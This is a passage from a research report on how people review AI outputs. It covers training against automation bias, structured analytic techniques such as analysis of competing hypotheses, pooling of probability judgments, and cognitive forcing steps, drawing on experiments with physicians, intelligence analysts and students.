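These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If the planted errors did not affect those three cases, and all six cases were equally hard, physicians chose the right diagnosis in most of the cases with bad advice, but only about 62%. So trained people remain vulnerable to AI errors, even when consulting the AI is optional.

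The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Researchers would also need to test untrained physicians, giving some good advice and others flawed advice. The trained physicians lost 14 points to the errors, so a 28-point loss among untrained physicians would mean the course had halved the damage, while a 14-point loss would mean it had no effect. The trial also didn't measure retention, which would require testing the same people again later.

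A companion trial also can't isolate the effect of training, because all its participants were trained. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who couldn't. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, a large benefit from the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so by the deference baseline, those physicians would have done better by accepting its answers. Together, the two trials suggest that after 20 hours of training, physicians still followed some bad advice and failed to use some good advice.

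Medical students who had heard a lecture on AI's limitations still had trouble telling helpful AI influence from harmful. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 of them rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than the remaining students did, so how influenced students felt did not indicate whether the AI had helped them. This study also had no comparison group without the lecture.

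Other measures can evidently help people who have already been trained. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a course taken months earlier, a traffic light can flag the particular case that needs a second look.

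### Practising on the machine's mistakes

A course can show trainees a machine failing instead of telling them that it can fail. Psychologists in Berlin tested this long before chatbots, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The operator could check the diagnosis against readings from the tanks and valves.

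*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes the first of these experiments. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure, missed faults, with 24 engineering students. For half, the aid missed two of ten faults during training. The rest trained with an aid that made no errors and received a warning. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

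| Error during the test | Warned only | Warned and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people, but exposure worked very well against the kind of error that trainees had seen and not at all against the other kind. Someone who has practised on invented citations may learn to check citations but still fail to notice that an AI left out a paragraph. Training material therefore has to include each important type of error, which reduces the advantage that training was supposed to have over checklists.

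The second row shows that people learn the same lesson from real failures. After missing one fault, the students who had only been warned became about as watchful as those who had been exposed to faults in training. The exposed students had avoided that first miss, which in a hospital might be the serious one. But students had to find out about a miss to learn from it, and a reviewer who never hears that an accepted output was wrong will remember it as another correct one.

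A related experiment shows how little training and a warning can achieve by themselves. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 42 people used a version of the same aid after thorough training on the system and an explicit warning to check its diagnoses. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of them followed it, though 13 of 14 people working without the aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but had spent no longer on each reading than when it was right. Their training had made checking a habit, but they seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in.

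The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated. They don't support the stronger reading that training is useless, because exposure substantially reduced one type of error.

Nobody knows how long the benefit of exposure lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training. A second experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* studied how 88 students' trust and checking changed with experience, but even its longest condition had only about two hours of work between an early failure and the final one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar design in *Misuse of automation* and report that seeing the aid fail had a stronger effect than seeing it succeed.

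That is reassuring only if failures are common enough. The 2012 paper proposes that each correct recommendation slightly raises trust and makes checking feel less necessary, while each failure has a strong opposite effect. On this account, exposure training fades because reviewers learn the opposite from their daily work, not simply because they forget it. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer sees about 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, and may not notice the wrong one. Training would then fade faster with a better AI, and a refresher every two months might come thousands of outputs too late.

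## Whether structured analytic techniques make analysts more accurate

Reviewers can use a written procedure for every judgment, however long ago they were last trained. US intelligence agencies have promoted such procedures for two decades. They call them structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for laying out and testing an analyst's reasoning. Some of the experiments on these techniques tested working professionals, so the results are useful evidence on whether structure makes people more accurate.

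Structured analytic techniques began as optional aids. Critics then blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly on intelligence failures. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required US agencies to use the techniques, and that most training programmes for analysts began to teach them. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

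Hardly anyone tested whether the techniques worked. A US government handbook from 2009 says that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, concluded that US intelligence agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques measurably improved their analysis.

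### How ACH works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed ACH to counter confirmation bias. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* presents it as an eight-step procedure. Suppose an online shop has stopped taking payments, and an AI assistant blames last night's software update. An engineer could check that diagnosis as follows:

1. List the possible explanations, such as the update, an expired security certificate or a fault at the payment company.
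2. List the relevant evidence, such as when the first payment failed, what the error messages say and whether other shops have the same problem.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well, since it can't help to choose between them.
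5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Identify what to watch for in future that would support or undermine it.

Much of this is sensible. An engineer who likes the AI's diagnosis may notice only that the failures began overnight, which is consistent with the update being the cause. Going along the row forces them to notice that a certificate could also have expired overnight. The fifth step is harder to defend, because it discards all the evidence for an explanation.

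### Why the scoring can mislead

Mandel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypotheses, each rated against five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. B therefore ranks higher, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this can matter. It uses the probability of each piece of evidence if a given hypothesis were true. ACH ratings aren't probabilities, but for illustration we can treat ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 as probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

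| Evidence | Rating for A | Probability if A is true | Rating for B | Probability if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | −2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| ACH score, or product of the probabilities | −2 | 0.066 | −1 | 0.026 |

If the five pieces of evidence are independent and the two hypotheses started out equally likely, A is about 2.5 times as likely as B (0.0656 / 0.0263). A therefore has a 71% chance of being true, but an analyst using ACH would choose B.

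ACH would give the right answer if the evidence against A were close to decisive. With the other numbers unchanged, B becomes the better choice once the fifth piece of evidence has less than a 4% chance of appearing if A is true. ACH seems to draw on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Mandel and colleagues object that few hypotheses in intelligence work are universal claims. Some AI outputs are, such as an assistant's statement that every test passes, which one failed test refutes. But a single odd error message rarely refutes an assistant's diagnosis of an outage.

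The ratings are also vague. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against one hypothesis, which therefore scores −5, and that three pieces count more heavily against another. If they differ only in how readily they use −2, the second hypothesis could score −6, −5 or −3. One analyst would then prefer the first hypothesis, another would have a tie and the last would prefer the second. (Mandel and colleagues, who devised the example, state the two preferences the wrong way round, but their point holds.)

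Finally, ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before anyone looks at the evidence. For a reviewer, the most important base rate is how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer notices something twice as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a right one. The chance that the output is wrong rises only to about 10%. A reviewer who ignored the base rate and assumed that right and wrong outputs were equally common would put it at 67%.

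### A trial with British analysts

Despite these theoretical objections, analysts might still do better with the method than without it if their unaided reasoning is bad enough. The most informative test was a single experiment, reported in two papers, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation who had an average of 14 months' experience. Mandel and colleagues report how accurate the analysts' probabilities were, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports how the analysts reached their conclusions.

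The researchers randomly assigned half the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use the method. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards. Everyone had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features were in each, such as speaking a certain language. Bayes' rule, with the features treated as independent, gives a 46% chance that the man was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

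| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Covered all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
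| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |

(Some totals are below 25 because a few untrained analysts didn't write down enough to classify.)

Training in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Trained analysts covered more of the evidence and were better at judging which features were useful. Their usefulness ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the features' real value, compared with 0.17 for untrained analysts. But they identified which of four tribes was correct about as often as untrained analysts did, and neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing.

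The extra thoroughness may have been wasted because ACH gave them a poor way of combining the evidence. Untrained analysts who rated the features well also tended to give better probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship among ACH users. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this, and each group was small, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Base rates probably mattered too. Acanda matches the 12 features best, narrowly ahead of Conda, but it is the least likely tribe once base rates are counted because it makes up only 5% of the population. An analyst who weighed every feature perfectly but ignored the base rates would therefore have picked the worst answer. ACH has no step for base rates, so this task was unusually hard for it, and it might do better where the possibilities are equally common to begin with. Output review isn't such a case, since most AI systems in use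 are right much more often than wrong.

The error in the last row is the average distance between an analyst's probability and the correct one. Someone who gave the Conda tribe 60% instead of the correct 46% would be off by 0.14. Mandel and colleagues say that ACH can make intelligence assessments worse, but the difference in error between 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The 95% interval runs from 0.11 worse with ACH to 0.02 better. The trial therefore doesn't establish that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely.

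The analysts' poor performance overall is more worrying than the comparison between groups. Both groups had a much higher average error than the score of about 0.14 that anyone would have got by ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe a 25% chance. Mandel and colleagues point out that the analysts did better than random numbers, which had an average error of 0.33, but that is a much easier standard to beat.

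### Other trials of ACH

An earlier American experiment had a more realistic task. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 employees of a research company to assess why a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa* exploded in 1989. The possible causes were a loading error, static electricity and sabotage by a crew member. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and the researchers arranged these so that the early rounds favoured the loading error and sabotage. (The same study appeared in a journal in 2008 under the names of Lehner and colleagues.)

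People gave more weight to evidence that agreed with what they already believed, though they could still tell which explanation each piece supported. ACH reduced this bias among people who had never worked as analysts, but not among those who had. Dhami and colleagues note that the experienced group was less biased to begin with, so ACH had less bias to correct. With 24 people divided by experience and by method, each group had only about six. The experiment also couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established the cause of the explosion. Cheikes and colleagues mention an even earlier test, by Folker, in which ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

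Later trials were less favourable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites an experiment by Whitesmith in which analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) found that neither analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) nor a method that broke Bayes' rule into steps improved accuracy. ACH also made people's probabilities less consistent with one another, and its users treated two pieces of evidence that always occurred together as if they were independent. A reviewer makes the same mistake by counting two news articles as separate support for an AI's claim when both repeat one press release.

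Maegherman and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. According to *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias gave similar estimates of guilt. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove.

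The 2024 paper also reports two new studies. In the first, 161 university students and staff saw evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. One hypothesis looked better only if they counted the supporting evidence and ignored the rest. Of those who saw the standard ACH matrix, 62% chose that hypothesis, compared with 67% of those who read the same information as text. When the researchers swapped the matrix's rows and columns, so that the evidence for each hypothesis ran across the page, 39% chose it. This is one result from one task, but it suggests that a team designing a review form should test the layout instead of copying an established one.

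In the second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems. About 19% relied only on supporting evidence, while 66% balanced evidence for and against. If most professionals already balance both kinds when they are given the evidence, a technique that makes them ignore half of it does little to help them. Finding the contrary evidence may be harder, but this study didn't test that.

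### Replies in defence of ACH

Supporters of ACH can reasonably say that half a day of training is too little. No good trial has compared short and long courses. Mandel and colleagues mention an unpublished comparison by Wheaton, in which people without ACH were more accurate than people with it, whether or not the latter had additional training, but they give too little detail for the comparison to be relied on. For now, the British result applies to the training that the organisation gave its analysts. An employer who wants to claim that a longer course works better would have to test it.

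A stronger reply is that the trial tested ACH as people practise it rather than as Heuer designed it. All 25 British analysts drew the matrix, but only five based their choice on the inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides. But relying only on inconsistent evidence gives the wrong answer in the example of hypotheses A and B, so following the method more closely might not have helped. A British defence manual also departs from Heuer's design. It tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and to add up all the scores, which would favour A.

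Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment is relevant to this reply, because an online form led participants through every step. The 227 participants, all Canadians with a degree, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Those using ACH did no better than the others on any measure of consistent reasoning. Some cases came in mirror-image pairs, for which a consistent person would give matching probabilities. The average mismatch was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But participants had only a one-page introduction to the method, so nobody has yet tested people who were both well trained and made to follow every step.

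The same experiment addresses the complaint that the tribe problem was artificial, since real intelligence doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel used phrases such as "highly likely" and informants of varying reliability, and ACH still didn't help. Because of these changes, the cases had no correct answers, so the researchers could measure only the consistency of people's judgments, not their accuracy.

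Mandel and colleagues also argue that if ACH fails on a neat problem, there is no reason to expect it to work on a messy one. This is less convincing, because a matrix is partly an aid to memory, and people need little help remembering 12 features printed on a page or three items about a graffiti suspect. The US handbook recommends ACH for large amounts of data. Of these trials, only the one on the USS *Iowa* came close to that, and it had 24 participants and no right answer. ACH might still help a reviewer working through hundreds of pages of an AI agent's activity, but there is no good evidence that it does.

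Another defence of ACH is transparency. Heuer's chapter recommends it when analysts want an audit trail showing what they considered and how they reached their judgment. In the British trial, though, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. Anyone who read those nine matrices as a record of the analysts' reasoning would have been misled. The matrices are still useful if somebody checks them, because a supervisor who compared each one with its conclusion could have found the mismatches and asked the nine analysts to explain them.

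### Judging the reasoning instead of the answer

Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that accuracy is a poor test of these techniques, because analysts deal in probabilities and circumstances change. He preferred to judge the quality of the analysis. Two studies of other techniques did so, with better results.

The first study, an online experiment funded by IARPA, compared people who reasoned without help, people who followed a technique with a fixed order of steps, and people who used a more flexible technique that let them move between steps. Those who used the flexible technique reasoned best. Similarly, in the code review trial, a simple checklist worked better on complex code than one that also prescribed a strategy. People may do better when a procedure reminds them what to consider but lets them choose the order.

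In the second study, *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques*, groups of professional analysts used a new technique called "Contending Analyses" on an online platform. They wrote better-reasoned reports than analysts using their usual methods. The difference was 1.37 standard deviations, a very large effect that would put the average report from the platform ahead of about 91% of the others. But the platform combined group work, new software and the new technique, so it is unclear how much the technique contributed.

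Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the British trial, ACH users would have scored well on completeness and testing their assumptions, but they were no more accurate. The quality of reasoning matters more when someone else will use the review to make a decision, such as managers deciding whether to release a model.

Artner and colleagues also looked at quality in a small pilot review of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others. But analysts may choose these techniques for questions with many possible outcomes, which would produce the same pattern. In some publications, the key assumptions and the logic of the technique were unclear, which is a further problem for the defence based on transparency.

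### Why the reviews disagree

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is the main favourable assessment. It draws on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and reports moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A 2023 review of the same three techniques found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for ACH.

The simplest explanation is that the evidence changed, since the British trial and the experiments by Whitesmith, by Maegherman and colleagues and by Karvetski and colleagues all appeared after the dissertation. Coulthart's findings were also less favourable to ACH than the overall verdict suggests. They indicate that looking for disconfirming evidence, the step that makes ACH distinctive, matters less than weighing evidence. An experiment with only 21 graduate students supported the same conclusion.

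A more recent review of ACH alone found six experiments and concluded that the method has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. One of its authors had helped run several of those experiments, so the review isn't fully independent. However, Whitesmith and Maegherman's group worked separately from that author and also found no benefit. There is therefore fairly good evidence that ACH has no large benefit, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

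The evidence supports brainstorming, but Coulthart found that working face to face makes people less creative. Research on idea generation has also found that people who work alone and then combine their lists produce more ideas than the same number of people talking together. Similarly, meetings in the software inspections added little to what people had found on their own.

*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter from a book by Whitesmith, finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of information affects intelligence analysis differently from other analysis. That makes these experiments more relevant to people checking AI outputs, although an analyst choosing between explanations has a different task from a reviewer accepting or rejecting one finished answer. The task in ACH is most similar to reviewing an AI's diagnosis when the reviewer can list the alternatives.

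### Analysts who don't follow the procedure

Structured techniques can improve analysts' accuracy only if analysts use them. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency, and one in three said they never did, although the law required the agencies to promote the techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had received training or thought the techniques valuable. Time pressure had no significant relationship with use, which is surprising because lack of time is an obvious reason to skip them. However, a survey this small could have missed a modest relationship, and it can't show whether training led analysts to use the techniques or whether those who already liked them sought out the training.

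Similarly, only about a third of the ACH-trained law students reported using the matrix. In their paper on the British trial, Dhami and colleagues cite a study by Trent and colleagues in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

Partial use of a procedure is harder to spot than refusal to use it. A manager at the British organisation would have seen 25 completed matrices, though only five analysts had followed the method's central rule. To find out whether reviewers follow a procedure, a team would have to compare what the reviewers wrote at each step with what they decided, at least for a sample of outputs.

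### Correcting and pooling judgments

An agency can use simple arithmetic to improve judgments after analysts have made them. This gives it an alternative to structured analytic techniques, though Mandel and colleagues report that intelligence professionals often answer criticism of the techniques by saying that agencies can't just do nothing.

One such method corrects probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The four tribes covered every possibility, so an analyst's probabilities should have totalled 100%. On average they totalled 154% without ACH and 177% with it. Suppose an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%. The method takes five points off each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100%. This correction cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, about 35%. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the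 groups, so most of the apparent harm from ACH came from totals that were too high.

The second method is to average several people's corrected probabilities. Averaging those of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below its original level. Most of the benefit came from the first few people. Adding a second analyst reliably reduced the error, as did adding a third, but adding a fourth or fifth did not.

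Some of this improvement is mechanical. Averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle, and it reduced the error of randomly generated probabilities by a similar amount. After correction, individual analysts were still no more accurate than someone who gave every tribe 25%, but the pooled estimate was more accurate than that. Pooling also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers, so the analysts evidently had some real information between them that was hard to see in any one person's answer. The exact percentages come from a single problem and probably won't hold elsewhere, but Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from correcting and pooling.

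In their experiment, participants gave probabilities before and after using ACH, and the pooled estimates were more accurate before. The gap grew as the groups got larger. A possible reason is that a shared procedure leads people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

Averaging reviewers' probability estimates for an AI output has an advantage over the majority vote in the earlier three-reviewer example, because it takes into account how sure each reviewer is. Suppose two reviewers each think an output is 55% likely to be right, and a third, who has noticed a serious problem, thinks it is 5% likely. A majority vote would accept the output. The average is 38%, so a team that accepted only outputs more likely right than wrong would reject it.

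A team can also adjust the probabilities given by reviewers who are consistently too cautious or too sure. Mandel and colleagues describe earlier work in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. If the outputs that a reviewer calls 70% likely to be right turn out to be right 90% of the time, the team can read that reviewer's 70% as 90%. This requires the team to record reviewers' probabilities and later find out which outputs were right. Few of the organisations that require structured techniques have kept such records for their own analysts.

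## Making reviewers think before they accept an AI output

Analysis of competing hypotheses has eight steps, too many for someone who checks hundreds of AI outputs a week. Cognitive forcing adds only one step, which makes reviewers think about an output before they can accept it.

The idea comes from medicine, which uses checklists and compulsory pauses before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They argue that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general opinion of how good it is, and rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits. Explanations may not change this, because some people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A step that forces people to think should break this habit at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues also cite medical research in which such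 steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did, although the later review by Tung and Melchiorre found mixed results for both tools and teaching.

| Step | Example for a bug in AI-written code | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Write down the likely cause before seeing the AI's diagnosis | The reviewer has their own answer to compare with the AI's |
| Wait | The diagnosis appears after 30 seconds | The reviewer starts forming a theory in the meantime |
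| Ask for the answer | The diagnosis stays hidden until the reviewer clicks a button | People pay more attention to advice they asked for |
| Complete a partial explanation | The AI names the faulty function but not the faulty line | The reviewer has to work out the rest, and may find that it doesn't fit |
| Name the assumptions | Say what the AI took for granted about the data | A wrong assumption exposes an error that fluent text hides |

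### The original experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three steps online with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and listed four replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It chose the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and chose another ingredient.

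Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button for it, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. Some had no AI. Each person worked under two conditions, with 12 scored questions in each. The table shows how well they chose what to remove.

| Result | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
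| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the last row can be calculated from the first two. The forcing steps raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%. They also seem to have raised the false rejection rate, from about 28% to about 33%, though a difference that small could easily be chance. Some of the people who had to click for the suggestion may never have looked at it. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the extra false rejections cancelled most of the benefit, and overall accuracy hardly changed. With or without a forcing step, participants did much worse than the deference baseline of 75%.

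The catch rate rose about three times as much as the false rejection rate. By the earlier formula, that is roughly break-even for an AI that is right 75% of the time, but far too little for one that is right 95% of the time. With the same changes, people reviewing 10,000 outputs from the more accurate AI would catch 80 more errors and reject 475 more good outputs. A hospital checking drug doses might accept that tradeoff, but most offices probably wouldn't.

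The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. They also did not undo the harm from bad advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who never saw its suggestions found the right ingredient almost twice as often as people who had a forcing step.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Answering before seeing the AI's output resembles sequential unmasking in forensic science, and it seems the most likely of these steps to keep a reviewer's judgment independent. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested it. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an AI's assessment, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted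 them in the last. Half the participants judged each case before confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the other half did the two steps in the reverse order.

In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its assessment. This shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that judging first protects people, because those who judged first hadn't seen the advice yet. A fairer test compares the groups after both had seen the wrong assessment, when 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, against 34.2% of the others. That difference was not significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right by themselves abandoned the right answer after seeing the AI's assessment.

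The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI assessments. Agudo and colleagues made the statements clearer, so that people could easily have reached the right verdict on their own. With the AI's assessment on screen, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three cases with wrong assessments right, compared with 29.5% of the others. There is no sign of a large advantage from judging first, but the results are compatible with one of up to about 13 percentage points.

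In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, and another 67 went wrong by choosing "medium", a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. A wrong assessment can therefore distort decisions even when reviewers don't accept it, and a manager who counted only how often reviewers agreed with a wrong AI would miss much of the damage. Agudo and colleagues don't report how often people rejected correct assessments when these were on screen, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

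They also describe earlier experiments whose results were more favourable to answering before seeing the AI's output. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw an algorithm's prediction, and then predicted again. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw the prediction of a program they knew was right 68% of the time. They changed their own prediction in only a minority of cases.

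Sticking to a first answer is useful only if that answer is better than the AI's. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing a simulated AI's, and rated their trust in the AI after each case. In cases where they had at first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. No doctor saw the AI's diagnosis first, so the order may not have caused these mistakes, but answering first didn't prevent either kind.

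A reviewer's first answer may be more useful as a separate record than as preparation for reading the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and an outside person or committee settle any disagreement. This is similar to the hybrid confirmation tree, which also keeps the human's answer separate from the AI's. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, at least two thirds of the first judgments contradicted the AI's wrong assessment. Sending every such disagreement to another reviewer would have flagged those cases even if the participant later accepted the AI's assessment.

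### Pauses and partial explanations

A compulsory wait is the easiest forcing step to add, since it needs no new questions or forms. Srinivasan and Thomason inserted pauses depending on how much participants said they trusted the AI. The pauses reduced overreliance but didn't stop people from rejecting good advice. The extra time can help someone who trusts the AI find a fault, but it may just make someone who distrusts it surer of their doubts. Pauses therefore seem better suited to moments when trust is high.

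Those moments are hard to identify in practice. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer people's trust from how they had used the AI, but the estimates weren't accurate enough, so a review tool would have to keep asking reviewers how much they trust the AI. Their groups were also small, with 30 people per condition for science questions and 20 for medical diagnosis.

Partial explanations work differently, by holding back information. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in two experiments with 264 and 210 people. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and those who saw the complete solution did better still.

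That is a serious objection to withholding information from a reviewer. Working out the missing part may help the reviewer, but a complete solution gives them more to check, and the error may be in the part the AI withheld. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues also support this objection, since the highlighted route helped people by showing exactly where it went through a wall.

Withholding part of an answer makes more sense in teaching. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novice programmers reason through the steps of a problem before an AI showed them its code. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), this engaged learners more effectively than the other techniques tested. But the aim was to help students learn to program, which is different from helping a reviewer find mistakes.

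### Questions about an AI's plan

Most of these experiments used short answers as outputs, but AI tools now often write a plan, carry it out, and return several pages of text or code. Checking the plan is an efficient way to find errors because a fault in it affects everything that follows, and it is much quicker to read than the finished work. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking reviewers questions about the plan would help them find its faults.

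Their 214 participants each reviewed AI output for five writing tasks. For one task, analysing 971 words of product reviews, the AI produced a six-step plan and a 521-word draft. The researchers planted a fault in three of the five plans. One had an incorrect step, one was missing a step, and one included a set of irrelevant steps. Each fault carried through to the draft. Participants first rated how ready the output was, then answered any questions they were asked about the plan, rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers used the feedback to judge whether participants had caught the fault or, for the two sound outputs, had objected without reason.

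One group answered questions about assumptions. They picked at least one step of the AI's plan and gave the assumption behind it, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. The plan for a library notice, for example, began with an engaging sentence, and one listed assumption was that readers are more likely to read a notice with an appealing opening. Another group answered "what if" questions. They chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants answered both kinds of question, and the rest only clicked a button to continue.

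| Comparison | Outcome | Effect size (*V*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption vs "what if" questions | Less overreliance | 0.19 | 0.008 |
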